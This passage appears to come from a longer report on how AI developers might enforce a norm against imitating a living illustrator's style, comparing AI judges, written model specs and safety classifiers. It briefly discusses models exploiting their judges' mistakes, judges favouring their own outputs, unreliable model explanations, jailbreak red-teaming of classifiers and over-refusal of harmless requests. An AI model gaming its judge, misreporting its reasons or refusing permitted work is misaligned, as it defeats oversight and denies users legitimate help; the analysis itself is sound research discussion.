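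Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should stop trying to delete styles. Like Semantic Surgery, they propose leaving the weights alone and suppressing a style only when somebody requests it. The system then has to recognise requests that describe the fox without naming its illustrator. Such add-ons also slow generation, by 14 to 126 per cent for the three that Xiahou and colleagues tested. Users of a released model can remove them as easily as a filter. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent this, so it can leave the model able to draw Rose Field's fox and concentrate on deciding who should get one.

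## Can a model judge style from written principles?

A company that keeps its model on its own servers could have a human editor decide who gets a fox like Rose Field's. The editor could look at the picture itself, which a name rule doesn't cover, and ask what it is for, which isn't part of a style score. But a service that makes a million pictures a day can't hire enough editors, so some developers have a language model decide from a written policy instead.

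Such an AI judge costs far less than an editor, but that alone doesn't make it better than a list of names. If each check costs one cent, a list that cost $100,000 to compile would become cheaper than the judge after ten million requests, which this service would receive in ten days. The judge is worth paying for only if it handles the cases that the list gets wrong.

### Turning principles into training data

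In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which trains a language model with written principles instead of people's ratings of harmful answers. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, quote Anthropic's description of its two phases. The model first criticises and revises its own answers, and then learns from an AI's comparisons between answers. For pictures, the procedure might go like this:

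1. The developer writes a principle, such as "avoid pictures that readers would take for a living illustrator's work".
2. The model draws a fox, criticises the drawing in light of the principle, and draws another. The developer fine-tunes the model on the second drawings.
3. The model draws two foxes for the same prompt, and an AI judge decides which one fits the principle better.
4. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a network that gives each picture a score, and then trains the model to draw pictures with high scores.

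In the last two steps, the training target is the judge's interpretation of the principle. The scores usually come from a formula like this one:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two pictures, and P is the probability that the judge prefers the first. If the judge prefers one fox with a probability of 60 per cent, the scores should differby about 0.41. At 95 per cent, they should differy by about 2.94. A low-confidence verdict therefore affects training less than a high-confidence one, provided the developer records the judge's confidence. This is an advantage over yes-or-no labels, which can't record degrees of confidence. But P measures the judge's own confidence, and five editors might disagree about a fox even when the judge's confidence is high.

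Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude was a short list of principles drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). An 84-page document replaced it in January 2026 and explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic unveils new constitution to guide Claude’s behaviour*, Claude now uses the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible responses for training later models.

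OpenAI introduced a different method, deliberative alignment, in late 2024. A model receives a prompt along with the relevant policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A second model that also has the policy grades the results, and OpenAI keeps those with high grades. It then trains the first model on the prompts, reasoning and answers without the policy text, so the model has to learn to recall the policy and reason from it. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the grader's scores as the reward.

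OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this method as helpful but incomplete, partly because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Suppose every training prompt that violated the style policy also named an artist. The model could learn to refuse any prompt containing an artist's name, while its written reasoning discussed how close the picture would be to the artist's work. A developer could discover this only by testing prompts that name an artist without asking for a close imitation, or the reverse, such as a list of Field's traits that leaves out the name.

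A model that reasons about the prompt also has to decide before there is a picture of the fox. It can guess that "thin violet outlines" will produce something like Field's work, but it can't know. If the likeness is accidental, nothing in the prompt points to it, so a person or a system still has to look at the finished picture.

### How an AI judge checks a picture

OpenAI already uses models to enforce its other image policies. According to the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model first checks each request against the policies and refuses those that break them. A "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to reason about content policies and the intent behind prompts, then checks any text and images that go into the image generator, and checks the result before the user sees it. It can block the image at either point.

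For the style norm, this arrangement has clear advantages over the methods in earlier sections. The judge could consider eight uploaded pictures together with the words "more like these", and it could catch a likeness that nobody asked for. It could also consider whether a prompt asks for a parody, which a style score can't do.

But a judge given only a policy and a picture can't tell whether the picture looks like Field's work unless it already knows her work. It may know Van Gogh's, but probably not that of an illustrator with two picture books. The developer would have to give it some of her pictures for comparison, and choosing them raises the same problems as choosing references for a style score. A grey cast from her scanner could mislead the judge as easily as it could mislead an encoder.

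OpenAI tested its system on difficult prompts written to produce forbidden images. With the main Images 2.5 model, 77.0 per cent of the prompts led to an acceptable picture, the system blocked 21.9 per cent, and 1.09 per cent produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. The last figure was 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The results have no row for artists' styles, so they don't show how well the system would enforce a style norm. They also don't measure over-blocking, because every prompt was meant to break a policy. That omission would matter more for style than for gore, since innocent pictures of foxes in gouache are common and some will look a little like Field's. An automated system labelled the results, and OpenAI acknowledges that some labels may be wrong. If the labelling system uses criteria similar to the judge's,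 it will tend to miss the same forbidden pictures.

OpenAI also reports that it now evaluates the harm an image could do, whereas it used to look mainly at whether the image matched a forbidden category. This suits harms that are visible in the picture. On the substitution reading, however, Field is harmed when a publisher prints the foxes instead of hiring her, and no one can tell from the picture whether that will happen.

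### What the published documents say about style

An AI judge can only apply a policy that somebody has written. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidance on model behaviour, has a section headed "Respect creators and their rights" (OpenAI, 2025). Its one-sentence rule tells models to respect creators, their work and their rights in it, while still trying to help the user. The rule has the highest level of authority, "root", so neither users nor developers who build on OpenAI's models can override it.

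In one of two examples, a user asks for the lyrics of a song still under copyright, and the model declines but offers to analyse the song's themes. In the other, it declines to get around a newspaper's paywall.

Both users want a particular work that they have no right to receive free. A judge that reasoned from these examples would probably forbid a model to reproduce one of Field's book covers but let it imitate her style. It could forbid both if it reasoned from the words "respect creators" instead, since many artists regard imitation by a machine as disrespectful. OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists suggests that it wanted imitation forbidden too, at least for images. OpenAI says the public document may leave out some details, so its internal policies may be clearer.

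The Spec gives slightly more guidance on uploaded pictures. OpenAI tells models to assume that users have the right to supply material they want translated, summarised or otherwise transformed. But this exception applies only to restricted and sensitive content and doesn't override other policies. It also covers only material the user has supplied, and a user who asks for "more like these" wants new pictures.

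Later updates don't seem to have been aimed at this problem. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced new principles for users under 18. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that this update also drops most style rules, but these concerned the model's own manner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, mentions the loss of sections such as "be curious" and objects to calling them style guidance.

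Two of the new values, care and human agency, could be relevant to the fox. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms, which an illustrator could cite in her favour. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to choose and act for themselves, which the father who wants a birthday card could cite. A judge would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

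### Explicit rules or good judgment?

OpenAI's March 2026 essay argues for writing down in detail how a model should behave. A more intelligent model can often do without rules in mathematics, where there is a right answer to find, but intelligence doesn't determine how to weigh an artist's interests against a user's. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, people outside the company would also have no boundary to debate. Finally, a model rarely has information about the user's situation or what will happen to its output, and a rule can replace guesswork.

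For unclear cases, OpenAI adds rubrics, which list the considerations a model should weigh, and short examples close to a boundary. It also proposes a useful test of a rule, which is whether one reader can answer a realistic prompt in a way that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. "Respect creators" fails this test for a fox with violet outlines, because the second reader could not clearly tell whether the image follows the rule.

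Anthropic puts more trust in judgment. A spokesperson told Nolan that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to cope with new situations. The constitution contains some absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping with a biological weapons attack, but Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasons and let the model apply them.

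Observers disagree about whether OpenAI and Anthropic are converging. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, presents OpenAI's October update to its Model Spec as following Anthropic's approach. Mowshowitz thinks the difference has grown, since OpenAI still writes principles of action and Anthropic emphasises character. OpenAI did say it wants models to use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover, which include almost all questions about artists' styles.

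Mor and colleagues, who discuss the choice in terms of rules and standards, point out that standards are harder to circumvent. That is an advantage here, because users and ChatGPT itself got around the ban on names by using three adjectives instead. But a standard gives more power to whoever applies it. A judge who applies one is independent of the legislature, whereas an AI company writes the policy and its own product applies it, so an illustrator who objects to a verdict has nobody independent to appeal to.

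They also argue that language models apply even detailed rules flexibly. They found that Meta's written policy on hate speech had become longer and more precise over a decade, while the company was moving to language models that work more like someone applying a standard. People who read the policy may therefore expect more predictability than they get. ChatGPT was similarly unpredictable when it refused to use Matisse's name one week and used it the next. By this argument, a long style policy could give artists false confidence, while a short one would at least make clear how much the model decides.

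The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* criticizes Anthropic's document for having no procedure for resolving conflicts between its aims. This is only partly fair, since the document ranks ethics above helpfulness. But the ranking doesn't help with the fox, because people who think style should be free see nothing unethical in drawing it. The judge would have to take a side in that dispute before it could apply the ranking.

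### A style principle with three examples

A developer who wanted to do better than "respect creators" might write:

> Do not show a picture that people who know a living artist's work would mistake for that artist's own, whether or not the prompt names the artist. Anyone may use materials, subjects and habits that many artists share. If a picture comes too close, keep its subject and change how it is drawn. Close imitation is acceptable for parody, for teaching, or with the artist's permission.

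This adopts the attribution reading, with exceptions for the uses that a style score blocks. Three boundary examples could go with it.

1. A user asks for "a fox in a raincoat, flat gouache, picture book". The fox has thick brown outlines and stands in a crowded street. Show the picture, because hundreds of illustrators work this way.
2. The user adds "thin violet outlines" and "lots of empty pavement", and the new picture could be a page from Rose Field's last book. Don't show it. Draw the fox again with other outlines and a different layout, although the user has named nobody.
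3. A drawing teacher asks for a tram stop drawn once with Field's outlines and once without them, for a handout. Show both drawings, with a label saying that Field made neither.

Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec because the considerations in each one point to the same answer, so a model learns little about hard cases. The first two examples here are meant to avoid this. They share a subject and a medium, so a model that compares them has to attend to the outlines and the layout. The students in Kornell and Bjork's experiments also learned painters' styles better when paintings by different artists were mixed together. But none of the examples here covers a fox with violet outlines in a crowded street.

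The table shows what the principle decides for the six test requests and what it leaves to the judge.

| Request | Decided by the text | Left to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A. Illustrator named | Her name makes no difference | Would people who know her work take the fox for hers? |
| B. Traits only | Same as A | Same as A, and are violet outlines hers or common property? |
| C. Studio or movement | Impressionism is free | Does "Ghibli" mean the work of a living artist? |
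| D. Uploaded pictures | Same as A | Who made the pictures, and did she agree? |
| E. Accidental likeness | Draw the fox again | How different does the new one have to be? |
| F. Parody, teaching, the artist | Allowed | Is the user telling the truth? |

Some of these gaps come from missing facts. The judge can't tell from the prompt whether the user is a teacher, and a more capable judge couldn't either. Asking won't help much, because a rival can claim to be a teacher. OpenAI faces the same difficulty with political persuasion aimed at a particular person, and its Spec has the model decline to tailor arguments even when the user asks to be persuaded, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A developer could verify the illustrator's identity through her account, but checking every teacher would be impractical, so the developer would have to either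 accept some lies or drop the exception for teaching.

The principle is also ambiguous. "People who know a living artist's work" could mean her editor or a parent who has read one of her books aloud forty times, and the text doesn't specify how many of them would have to be fooled. The developer could replace the phrase with "at least three of five children's book editors". This would make the principle clearer, but the judge would then have to predict how editors vote. It could learn to do so only if the developer first collected such votes, which is the slow work that a written principle seemed to avoid.

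Even a very long policy would not fully cover habits that many artists share. If twenty illustrators adopt violet outlines after seeing Field's books, the outlines gradually become a shared habit, even though the policy has not changed. The judge has to detect this from pictures, and a model trained before the fashion spread will keep attributing the outlines to her.

### Do different judges fill the gaps in the same way?

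Early experiments suggested that a model can learn a lot from a short written principle. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu and colleagues trained models with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised from it to avoid harmful behaviours it didn't mention, such as expressing a desire for power. But more detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms. Style needs that finer control, because a principle about what's best for humanity gives little guidance on choices such as whether to paint a fox in gouache.

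*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether companies' models follow the companies' own published guidelines. The researchers split the guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements, had a model write test prompts for each statement, and kept 20 prompts per statement. They then collected responses from 16 models by six developers. For each response, an AI judge received the statement, with examples of responses that did and didn't follow it, and gave a yes-or-no verdict, an explanation and a confidence score.

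Averaged over three judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's guidelines in 84 per cent of cases, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's in 74 per cent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's in 64 per cent. (Elsewhere the paper gives 79 per cent for GPT-4.1.) Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to produce both good and bad responses, so these aren't rates for everyday use, and all the models are now old. Newer versions weren't reliably better, as GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's guidelines less well than the earlier GPT-4o did.

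The differences between the judges matter more for style. Given the same text and examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash was relatively lenient and GPT-4.1 relatively harsh. Each also slightly preferred its own responses when it applied its own company's guidelines. A developer who uses one model both to draw foxes and to judge them should therefore expect it to favour its own drawings somewhat, though Ahmed and colleagues measured this preference only for text.

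Wording also made a difference. Ahmed and colleagues found it straightforward to evaluate an OpenAI statement under which refusals should be about one sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. The Claude models did well on OpenAI's guidelines overall but badly on this statement, because many of their refusals were long. Ahmed and colleagues thought a statement about preventing imminent harm was poorly worded, and that ambiguous wording could lead judges to mark down responses that kept to a statement's spirit. The phrase "would take for that artist's own" is much closer to the second statement, because it can't be checked by counting sentences.

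Developers can find weak wording by looking for prompts on which models disagree. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated situations in which two reasonable principles conflict and gave them to twelve models. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and strong divergence was a good predictor of a problem in the guidelines, such as a contradiction or an ambiguity. A developer could do the same for style by giving several AI judges a thousand foxes and studying the ones they disagree on. These would make better boundary examples than foxes the developer invented.

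*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for AI* (2025) borrows two remedies for inconsistent interpretation from law. One is to rewrite a rule until different interpreters agree about it more often, as a legislature might amend an unclear statute. The other is to give interpreters instructions on how to read the rule, similar to the canons that courts use. Both made interpreters more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real conversations with chatbots.

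Consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the interpreters are right. The easiest way to make judges agree about the fox would be to rewrite the principle to mention only names.

### Testing a judge of style against people

To find out whether an AI judge applies the attribution reading correctly, a developer has to compare it with people, which is difficult because people often disagree about style. Trained readers and art historians agreed only moderately, and the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study hardly agreed at all. An AI judge that agreed with general readers only as much as they agree with each other would be nearly useless.

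The comparison should therefore use several people's votes on each picture. Suppose every fox either is or isn't recognisably Field's, the two are equally common, and each editor is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Two editors will agree on 68 per cent of the foxes, which gives a κ of 0.36. A perfect judge would agree with any single editor only 80 per cent of the time, but with the majority of five editors 94 per cent of the time. A developer who collects only one rating per picture, as *StyleJudge* mostly did, can't tell whether low agreement comes from the judge's errors or the editor's.

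Percentages of agreement can also mislead when violations are rare. If two AI judges each block 2 of 100 fox pictures, and never the same ones, they agree on 96 of the 100. But they disagree about every picture that either of them blocked, and their κ is about −0.02. A developer who wants to know whether judges agree about imitation has to test them on a set with plenty of near misses.

Adding more AI judges would help less than adding editors if the judges learned from similar data. Three encoders trained without style tags all confused Levitan with Shishkin, and three language models might all label a Shishkin-like forest a Levitan. Judges that have never seen Field's work may instead all reject every image as not in her style.

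### Has the vagueness only moved?

Sceptics can object that the developer still hasn't defined Field's style. The written principle depends on what people "would take for" hers, and the judge decides that using billions of weights that nobody can interpret. The norm could also change while the text stayed the same. If the developer replaced a harsh judge with a lenient one, some foxes that had been forbidden would be allowed, and artists couldn't tell from reading the policy.

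The usual reply is that law works this way too. OpenAI compares its Spec to a constitution supported by case law, because no written document anticipates every case and somebody has to rule explicitly on the unclear ones. Unlike a style score, a model judge's verdict can also come with reasons. If the stated reason for allowing a picture of a fox is that violet outlines are common in picture books, the artist can answer that they became common only after her second book. The developer can then change the verdict and add the fox to the examples.

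This is a good reply as long as the judge's stated reasons are its real ones. Mor and colleagues warn that models' explanations of their decisions may be very limited and unreliable. A judge might block a fox because of its grey cast but cite its outlines as the reason. A developer can check for this by changing the feature the explanation cites. If the judge cites the violet outlines, the developer can recolour them brown and submit the fox again. If the judge still blocks it and gives no other reason, its first explanation was at best incomplete.

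Precedents are easier to rely on because a developer can check a judge against them without knowing why it decided as it did. Suppose editors have settled 500 disputed foxes. Before switching to a new judge, the developer can run it on all 500 and publish how many verdicts change and in which direction. If the norm has become more lenient, artists can see that from the results, even if nobody can explain the change from the judge's weights. A name rule doesn't need this test, but developers also can't use disputed foxes to refine it.

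The editors have to settle these cases themselves. If the judge's verdicts became precedents automatically, an imitation that it wrongly attributed to Field would join the pictures it used to recognise her work. Each accepted forgery made van Meegeren's next "Vermeer" more convincing in much the same way. The developer should also keep some of the 500 foxes out of training. An image model that trains against a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as it can with a style score. The judge may then write a sensible explanation for allowing a fox that every editor would recognise.

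## Do other vague norms fail in the same way?

Names, style scores, erasure and written principles each miss part of the style norm, and the most obvious explanation is that the norm has no definition. People apply many other norms that they can't define, and developers have trained classifiers for some of them. If vagueness were the main problem, those classifiers should fail in much the same way as a style filter.

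### Sexual pictures

In 1964 the United States Supreme Court decided whether Ohio could punish a cinema manager for showing the French film *Les Amants*. The Constitution protected the film unless it was obscene. Justice Potter Stewart thought the law could reach only hard-core pornography, and said he might never be able to define it. "But I know it when I see it," he wrote, and he concluded that this film did not qualify. Six of the nine justices sided with the manager, but no majority agreed on the reason.

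One judge's reaction doesn't give anybody else much guidance. For several years after *Redrup v. New York* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned convictions whenever at least five justices, each applying their own test, thought the material wasn't obscene. It usually gave no reasons, so publishers could see what the Court had allowed but had to guess why.

In *Miller v. California* (1973), five justices finally agreed on a test for obscenity. A work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct listed in state law in a patently offensive way, and if as a whole it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A program could check a picture against the list of conduct fairly easily, but it would struggle with the rest, which depends on the community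 and on the whole work. Justice William Brennan, who had written an earlier test in 1957, had by then concluded that no definition would be clear enough, and Stewart joined his dissent.

OpenAI had an easier task when it built a classifier for DALL-E 3, because a company can forbid far more than a state can. OpenAI wanted to catch "racy" pictures, meaning those with nudity or sexual content, and didn't have to judge their artistic value. The classifier passed each picture's CLIP embedding to a small network that scored it.

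For the first training labels, a text filter marked each prompt as safe or unsafe, and OpenAI gave the resulting picture the same label. Some of the labels were wrong because an unsafe prompt could produce a harmless picture. A developer who labels every picture from a prompt containing "Rose Field" as an imitation risks the same error.

To clean the labels, OpenAI ran the pictures through an image-checking service from Microsoft. The service's yes-or-no answers were unreliable, but it also gave a confidence score. OpenAI checked 1,024 pictures by hand to find a better cut-off for that score, then used it to relabel the rest.

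Some pictures were objectionable only in one small area, so OpenAI took harmless pictures and replaced a fifth of each with a racy picture. It also made copies with a harmless picture pasted into the same place, because otherwise the classifier could have learned to detect the pasting. The table shows how many of 64 especially hard racy pictures the classifier caught as OpenAI added each change.

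| Change | Caught, out of 64 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Labels mostly from prompts | 1 | 1.6% |
| Better training settings | 7 | 10.9% |
| Cleaned labels | 24 | 37.5% |
| More cleaned data | 31 | 48.4% |
| Pasted pictures | 41 | 64.1% |
| Checking three parts of each picture | 50 | 78.1% |

Better data accounts for 34 of the 49 extra pictures. Many of the hard pictures had small offensive areas, which the classifier had learned to find from the pasted examples, so the gain on ordinary pictures was smaller. On pictures from an early trial, detection rose from 73.5 to 93.9 per cent. On another test, false alarms fell from 22.3 to 10.4 per cent while detection hardly changed.

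Nobody had defined raciness any better in the meantime. But OpenAI could start from a service that already recognised racy pictures, whereas no company sells one that recognises a picture by Rose Field. Pasting wouldn't help much either, because her style covers the whole page.

Even this broad category was similar to some permitted content. OpenAI found that earlier filters on its training data had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to generate images of women. The company loosened the broad filters and relied more on narrow ones.

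### Toxic comments

Classifiers for toxic comments can also score very well, but their scores depend on whose opinion counts as correct. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines a Google Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, each rated by four to ten people. Researchers usually measure how often a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. The best classifiers reached about 0.95 when researchers treated the majority's label as correct.

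Gordon and colleagues compared the classifiers with each rater's opinion instead. Some raters had seen the same comment twice, so the researchers could estimate how often people contradict themselves and correct for it. In one example, six out of ten raters call a comment toxic. After the correction, 54 per cent of the labels count as settled opinions that it is toxic and 28 per cent as settled opinions that it isn't. The best a classifier can do on that comment is to answer "toxic", which agrees with 54 / (54 + 28), or about 66 per cent, of the settled opinions.

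A classifier that always matched the majority would score only 0.73 over the whole collection. The same correction barely affected deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses. The best possible accuracy was 99.7 per cent for that task, 91.1 per cent for naming the object in a small photograph, and 79.5 per cent for rating adult content on web pages.

The figure for adult content suggests that OpenAI's classifier may look better than it would to the public, because OpenAI tested it against its own labels. (The web pages had five possible ratings, though, and people have more room to disagree about five ratings than about two.)

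Newer language models haven't removed the problem. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether the comments were sexist. The raters split on 34 per cent of the comments. GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models trained on the majority labels got 30 to 45 per cent of the contested comments wrong, compared with 9 to 23 per cent of the unanimous ones.

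Overall agreement (κ = 0.53) was about the same as among the art historians who labelled period styles. Each rater was right on at least 95 per cent of the deliberately clear comments, and raters repeated their own earlier verdicts 93 per cent of the time on average. This looks like Hart's core and penumbra, with raters who are each consistent but draw the line in different places.

Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the raters' definition of sexism reduced its false alarms, but many remained. In one group of 89 comments that it wrongly flagged and the smaller models got right, 35 gave women religious advice or advice about modesty. All three raters had judged 23 of those 35 not sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra had read the same definition as the raters but, unlike the smaller models, had not learned from a large number of their decisions.

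Keeping individual votes, which seemed a sensible precaution for pictures of foxes, had mixed results for comments rated for sexism. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained models on the share of raters who had called a comment sexist, the predictions mostly moved closer to the raters' judgments on contested comments and further from them on unanimous ones. No model could reliably pick out the contested comments, so a developer who hopes to send only the disputed fox pictures to human editors may have trouble finding them.

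Some norms can't be applied to a text without knowing who wrote it. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have reclaimed as signs of solidarity. They asked 21 members of these groups to judge tweets containing the slurs. Agreement was very low, between 0.06 and 0.21 on a scale where 0 means chance. Specifying whether the author belonged to the group hardly helped. Agreement on whether to report a tweet was 0.18 when raters assumed the author was a member and 0.15 when they assumed the author wasn't. The sample was small and the raters had no training, but the result suggests that giving people more information won't necessarily make them agree.

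One response is to stop looking for a single answer. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that only half of participants agreed with a widely used classifier when it rated content 90 per cent likely to be toxic. Setting a separate threshold for each person greatly improved accuracy. This makes sense for comments, because the reader who sets the threshold is also the person the comment might upset. It wouldn't work for style, because the father who wants a birthday card would set the threshold and Field would bear the consequences. *Jury Learning (2022)* offers a more promising approach, in which the developer openly chooses whose predicted votes decide a case. For Field's foxes, the developer could choose a panel of children's book editors.

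### Dangerous technical requests

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic turned a written policy into training data for classifiers that guard a language model. Constitutional AI changes the model that answers, while these classifiers watch it from outside. In general terms, the method goes like this:

1. The developer writes a list of forbidden content and a list of allowed content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list refers to substances that an international treaty already names. The allowed list includes school chemistry, household products and cooking.
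2. A language model writes many requests and answers for the topics on both lists.
3. Programs translate, reword and disguise these examples, so that the classifiers learn to recognise a topic in unfamiliar forms.
4. The developer trains one classifier to check requests and another to check answers while the model is writing them. Ordinary harmless conversations serve as further examples of what to allow.
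5. The developer sets the thresholds by weighing missed attacks against false alarms.

The model with classifiers blocked 95 per cent of a set of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without them. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and cost 23.7 per cent more to run. An earlier prototype refused about 44 per cent of traffic, too much for a usable product.

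Training on examples from the allowed list raised the classifiers' robustness by over 40 per cent, even though their training data already included harmless conversations. A style policy would probably also benefit from an allowed list, with hundreds of examples of gouache animals that anyone may draw.

Refusal rates on ordinary traffic are low partly because people rarely ask about chemistry. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4 per cent of real users' chemistry questions. On two sets of exam questions, they wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the easier chemistry questions and 26 per cent of the expert-level ones.

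Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some harmful answers look innocent unless read with the request, for example when the two use a private code. They therefore had one classifier read both together. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in about 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. Chance could explain the difference because the counts are so small, but the reasoning is sound, since a classifier can't decode an answer without the key.

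Running the combined classifier on every exchange took a lot of compute, so the final system runs a very light check on each one and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. It uses about a fortieth as much compute, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic.

A developer that fears missing a dangerous biology question may accept blocking many harmless ones. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the safeguards passed almost all biology questions to a weaker model, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced narrower safeguards that reduced these handovers by about 85 per cent.

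Models with similar detection rates can also differ greatly in how often they refuse innocent users. *BioFirewall (2026)* gave three other Claude models sequences for toxins and benign biological sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 per cent of the toxins and 6.6 per cent of the benign sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 per cent of the toxins but 37.6 per cent of the benign sequences. Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing.

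### What separates the norms that work?

The four norms differ in at least five ways that could affect how well a classifier enforces them.

| Property | Sexual pictures | Toxic comments | Dangerous technical requests | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed core | Large for explicit pictures | Moderate, tiny for reclaimed slurs | Large, partly fixed by treaty | Probably large for distinctive artists, unknown for most |
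| Does the output settle the case? | Mostly, if all nudity counts | Often not | Usually, sometimes only with the request | Settles likeness, but not permission or use |
| Outside facts that matter | Artistic value, consent of the people shown | Who is speaking, and to whom | Who is asking, and why | Whether the artist is alive or has agreed, what the picture is for |
| Closest permitted neighbours | Medical pictures, nudes in art | The same words from another speaker | Expert chemistry and biology | Colleagues' pictures, the artist's own requests |
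| Costlier error | Usually a miss | Disputed | A miss, by far | Disputed |

A missing definition doesn't explain the pattern well. "Racy" was as vague at the end of OpenAI's work as at the beginning, yet the classifier went from catching 1 hard picture to 50. Sharma and colleagues also applied their improved method to the same kind of dangerous content as their prototype, and refusals fell from about 44 per cent of traffic to under 2 per cent, partly because the list of what to allow was longer.

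The errors seem to depend more on how closely permitted cases resemble forbidden ones. The same chemistry classifiers, trained on the same rules, raised about 17 times as many false alarms on expert questions as on easier ones. The style score likewise worked well with Goya and badly with Levitan, whose forests look much like Shishkin's. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on the chemistry questions, so some of this difficulty should shrink as models improve.

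Improving the classifier won't help when the permitted case and the forbidden one are identical. A reclaimed slur can match a hateful one word for word, and the fox that Field orders for her own book can match the one a rival orders. The cases differ in facts that the classifier isn't given. OpenAI and Anthropic largely avoided this problem by writing rules that don't depend on such facts. OpenAI's classifier treats a nude the same whether or not it is great art, and Anthropic's chemistry rules apply whether or not the user is a licensed researcher.

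A developer can justify such blunt rules when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. The artist who wanted a nude and the chemist who wanted an answer both lose something, but most people accept that. But a blunt rule against toxic comments may silence the people it should protect, and a blunt style rule would deny gouache to everyone.

Disagreement between people still matters because it predicts which comments a classifier will get wrong and limits how many people any verdict can satisfy. But some of it arises because a rule leaves unclear what it covers, and longer rules can fix that. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote a detailed rulebook for each of three categories of harmful conversation, including one of over 300 lines for harassment. With these rulebooks, models from different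 companies disagreed up to 57 times less often on some measures than when they had only a paragraph.

The length of the definition mattered most for "non-violent crime", which can include anything from fraud to hacking, and least for hate speech. Three people with the full rulebook disagreed about the intent behind 30 per cent of conversations about non-violent crime, while three language models disagreed about 8 per cent. Berlin and Swanda think people can't keep so many rules in mind and fall back on intuition. A rulebook of that length could settle whether a studio counts as a living artist, but it would help less in deciding whether a particular fox looks like Field's, which isn't a question about the scope of a category.

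Four norms are too few to separate the effects of five properties, and the tests measured different things. Comparisons within a single norm, such as between easy and expert chemistry, are therefore better evidence than the table as a whole.

### Is style too trivial to be a useful comparison?

A critic could object that style tells us little about safety. A classifier that misses a request for help with a nerve agent could lead to many deaths, a far greater harm than the commission Field may lose when a filter misses an imitation. To prevent those deaths, a developer can forbid a wide margin around the dangerous material, as Anthropic did with biology, so it doesn't need to know exactly where the danger begins. Style is difficult mostly because it has no such margin.

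People also dispute whether the style norm should exist at all. When editors disagree about a fox, some of them may be voting on whether imitation is wrong. Hardly anyone defends a right to chemical weapons, so people argue instead about how to enforce the norm against them.

The two kinds of norm also face different opponents. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its prototype, offered up to $15,000 for a successful method, and estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Most users who want a fox like Field's will try a few adjectives and give up. If a style filter held up against these users, that would be very little evidence that it could resist a determined attacker.

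These are good reasons not to generalize from pictures of foxes to rules about weapons. They apply much less to rules about harassment, hate speech or sexual content, which people also dispute and where permitted content also closely resembles prohibited content. Even in biology, Anthropic later narrowed the wide margin so that people could ask about their symptoms and lab results, and then had to distinguish more carefully between similar questions.

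Low stakes also make research easier to publish. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their method out of the paper to protect the system, and nobody should publish a collection of nearly dangerous chemistry answers. If Field agreed, researchers could publish a thousand foxes on either side of the line, along with the editors' votes.
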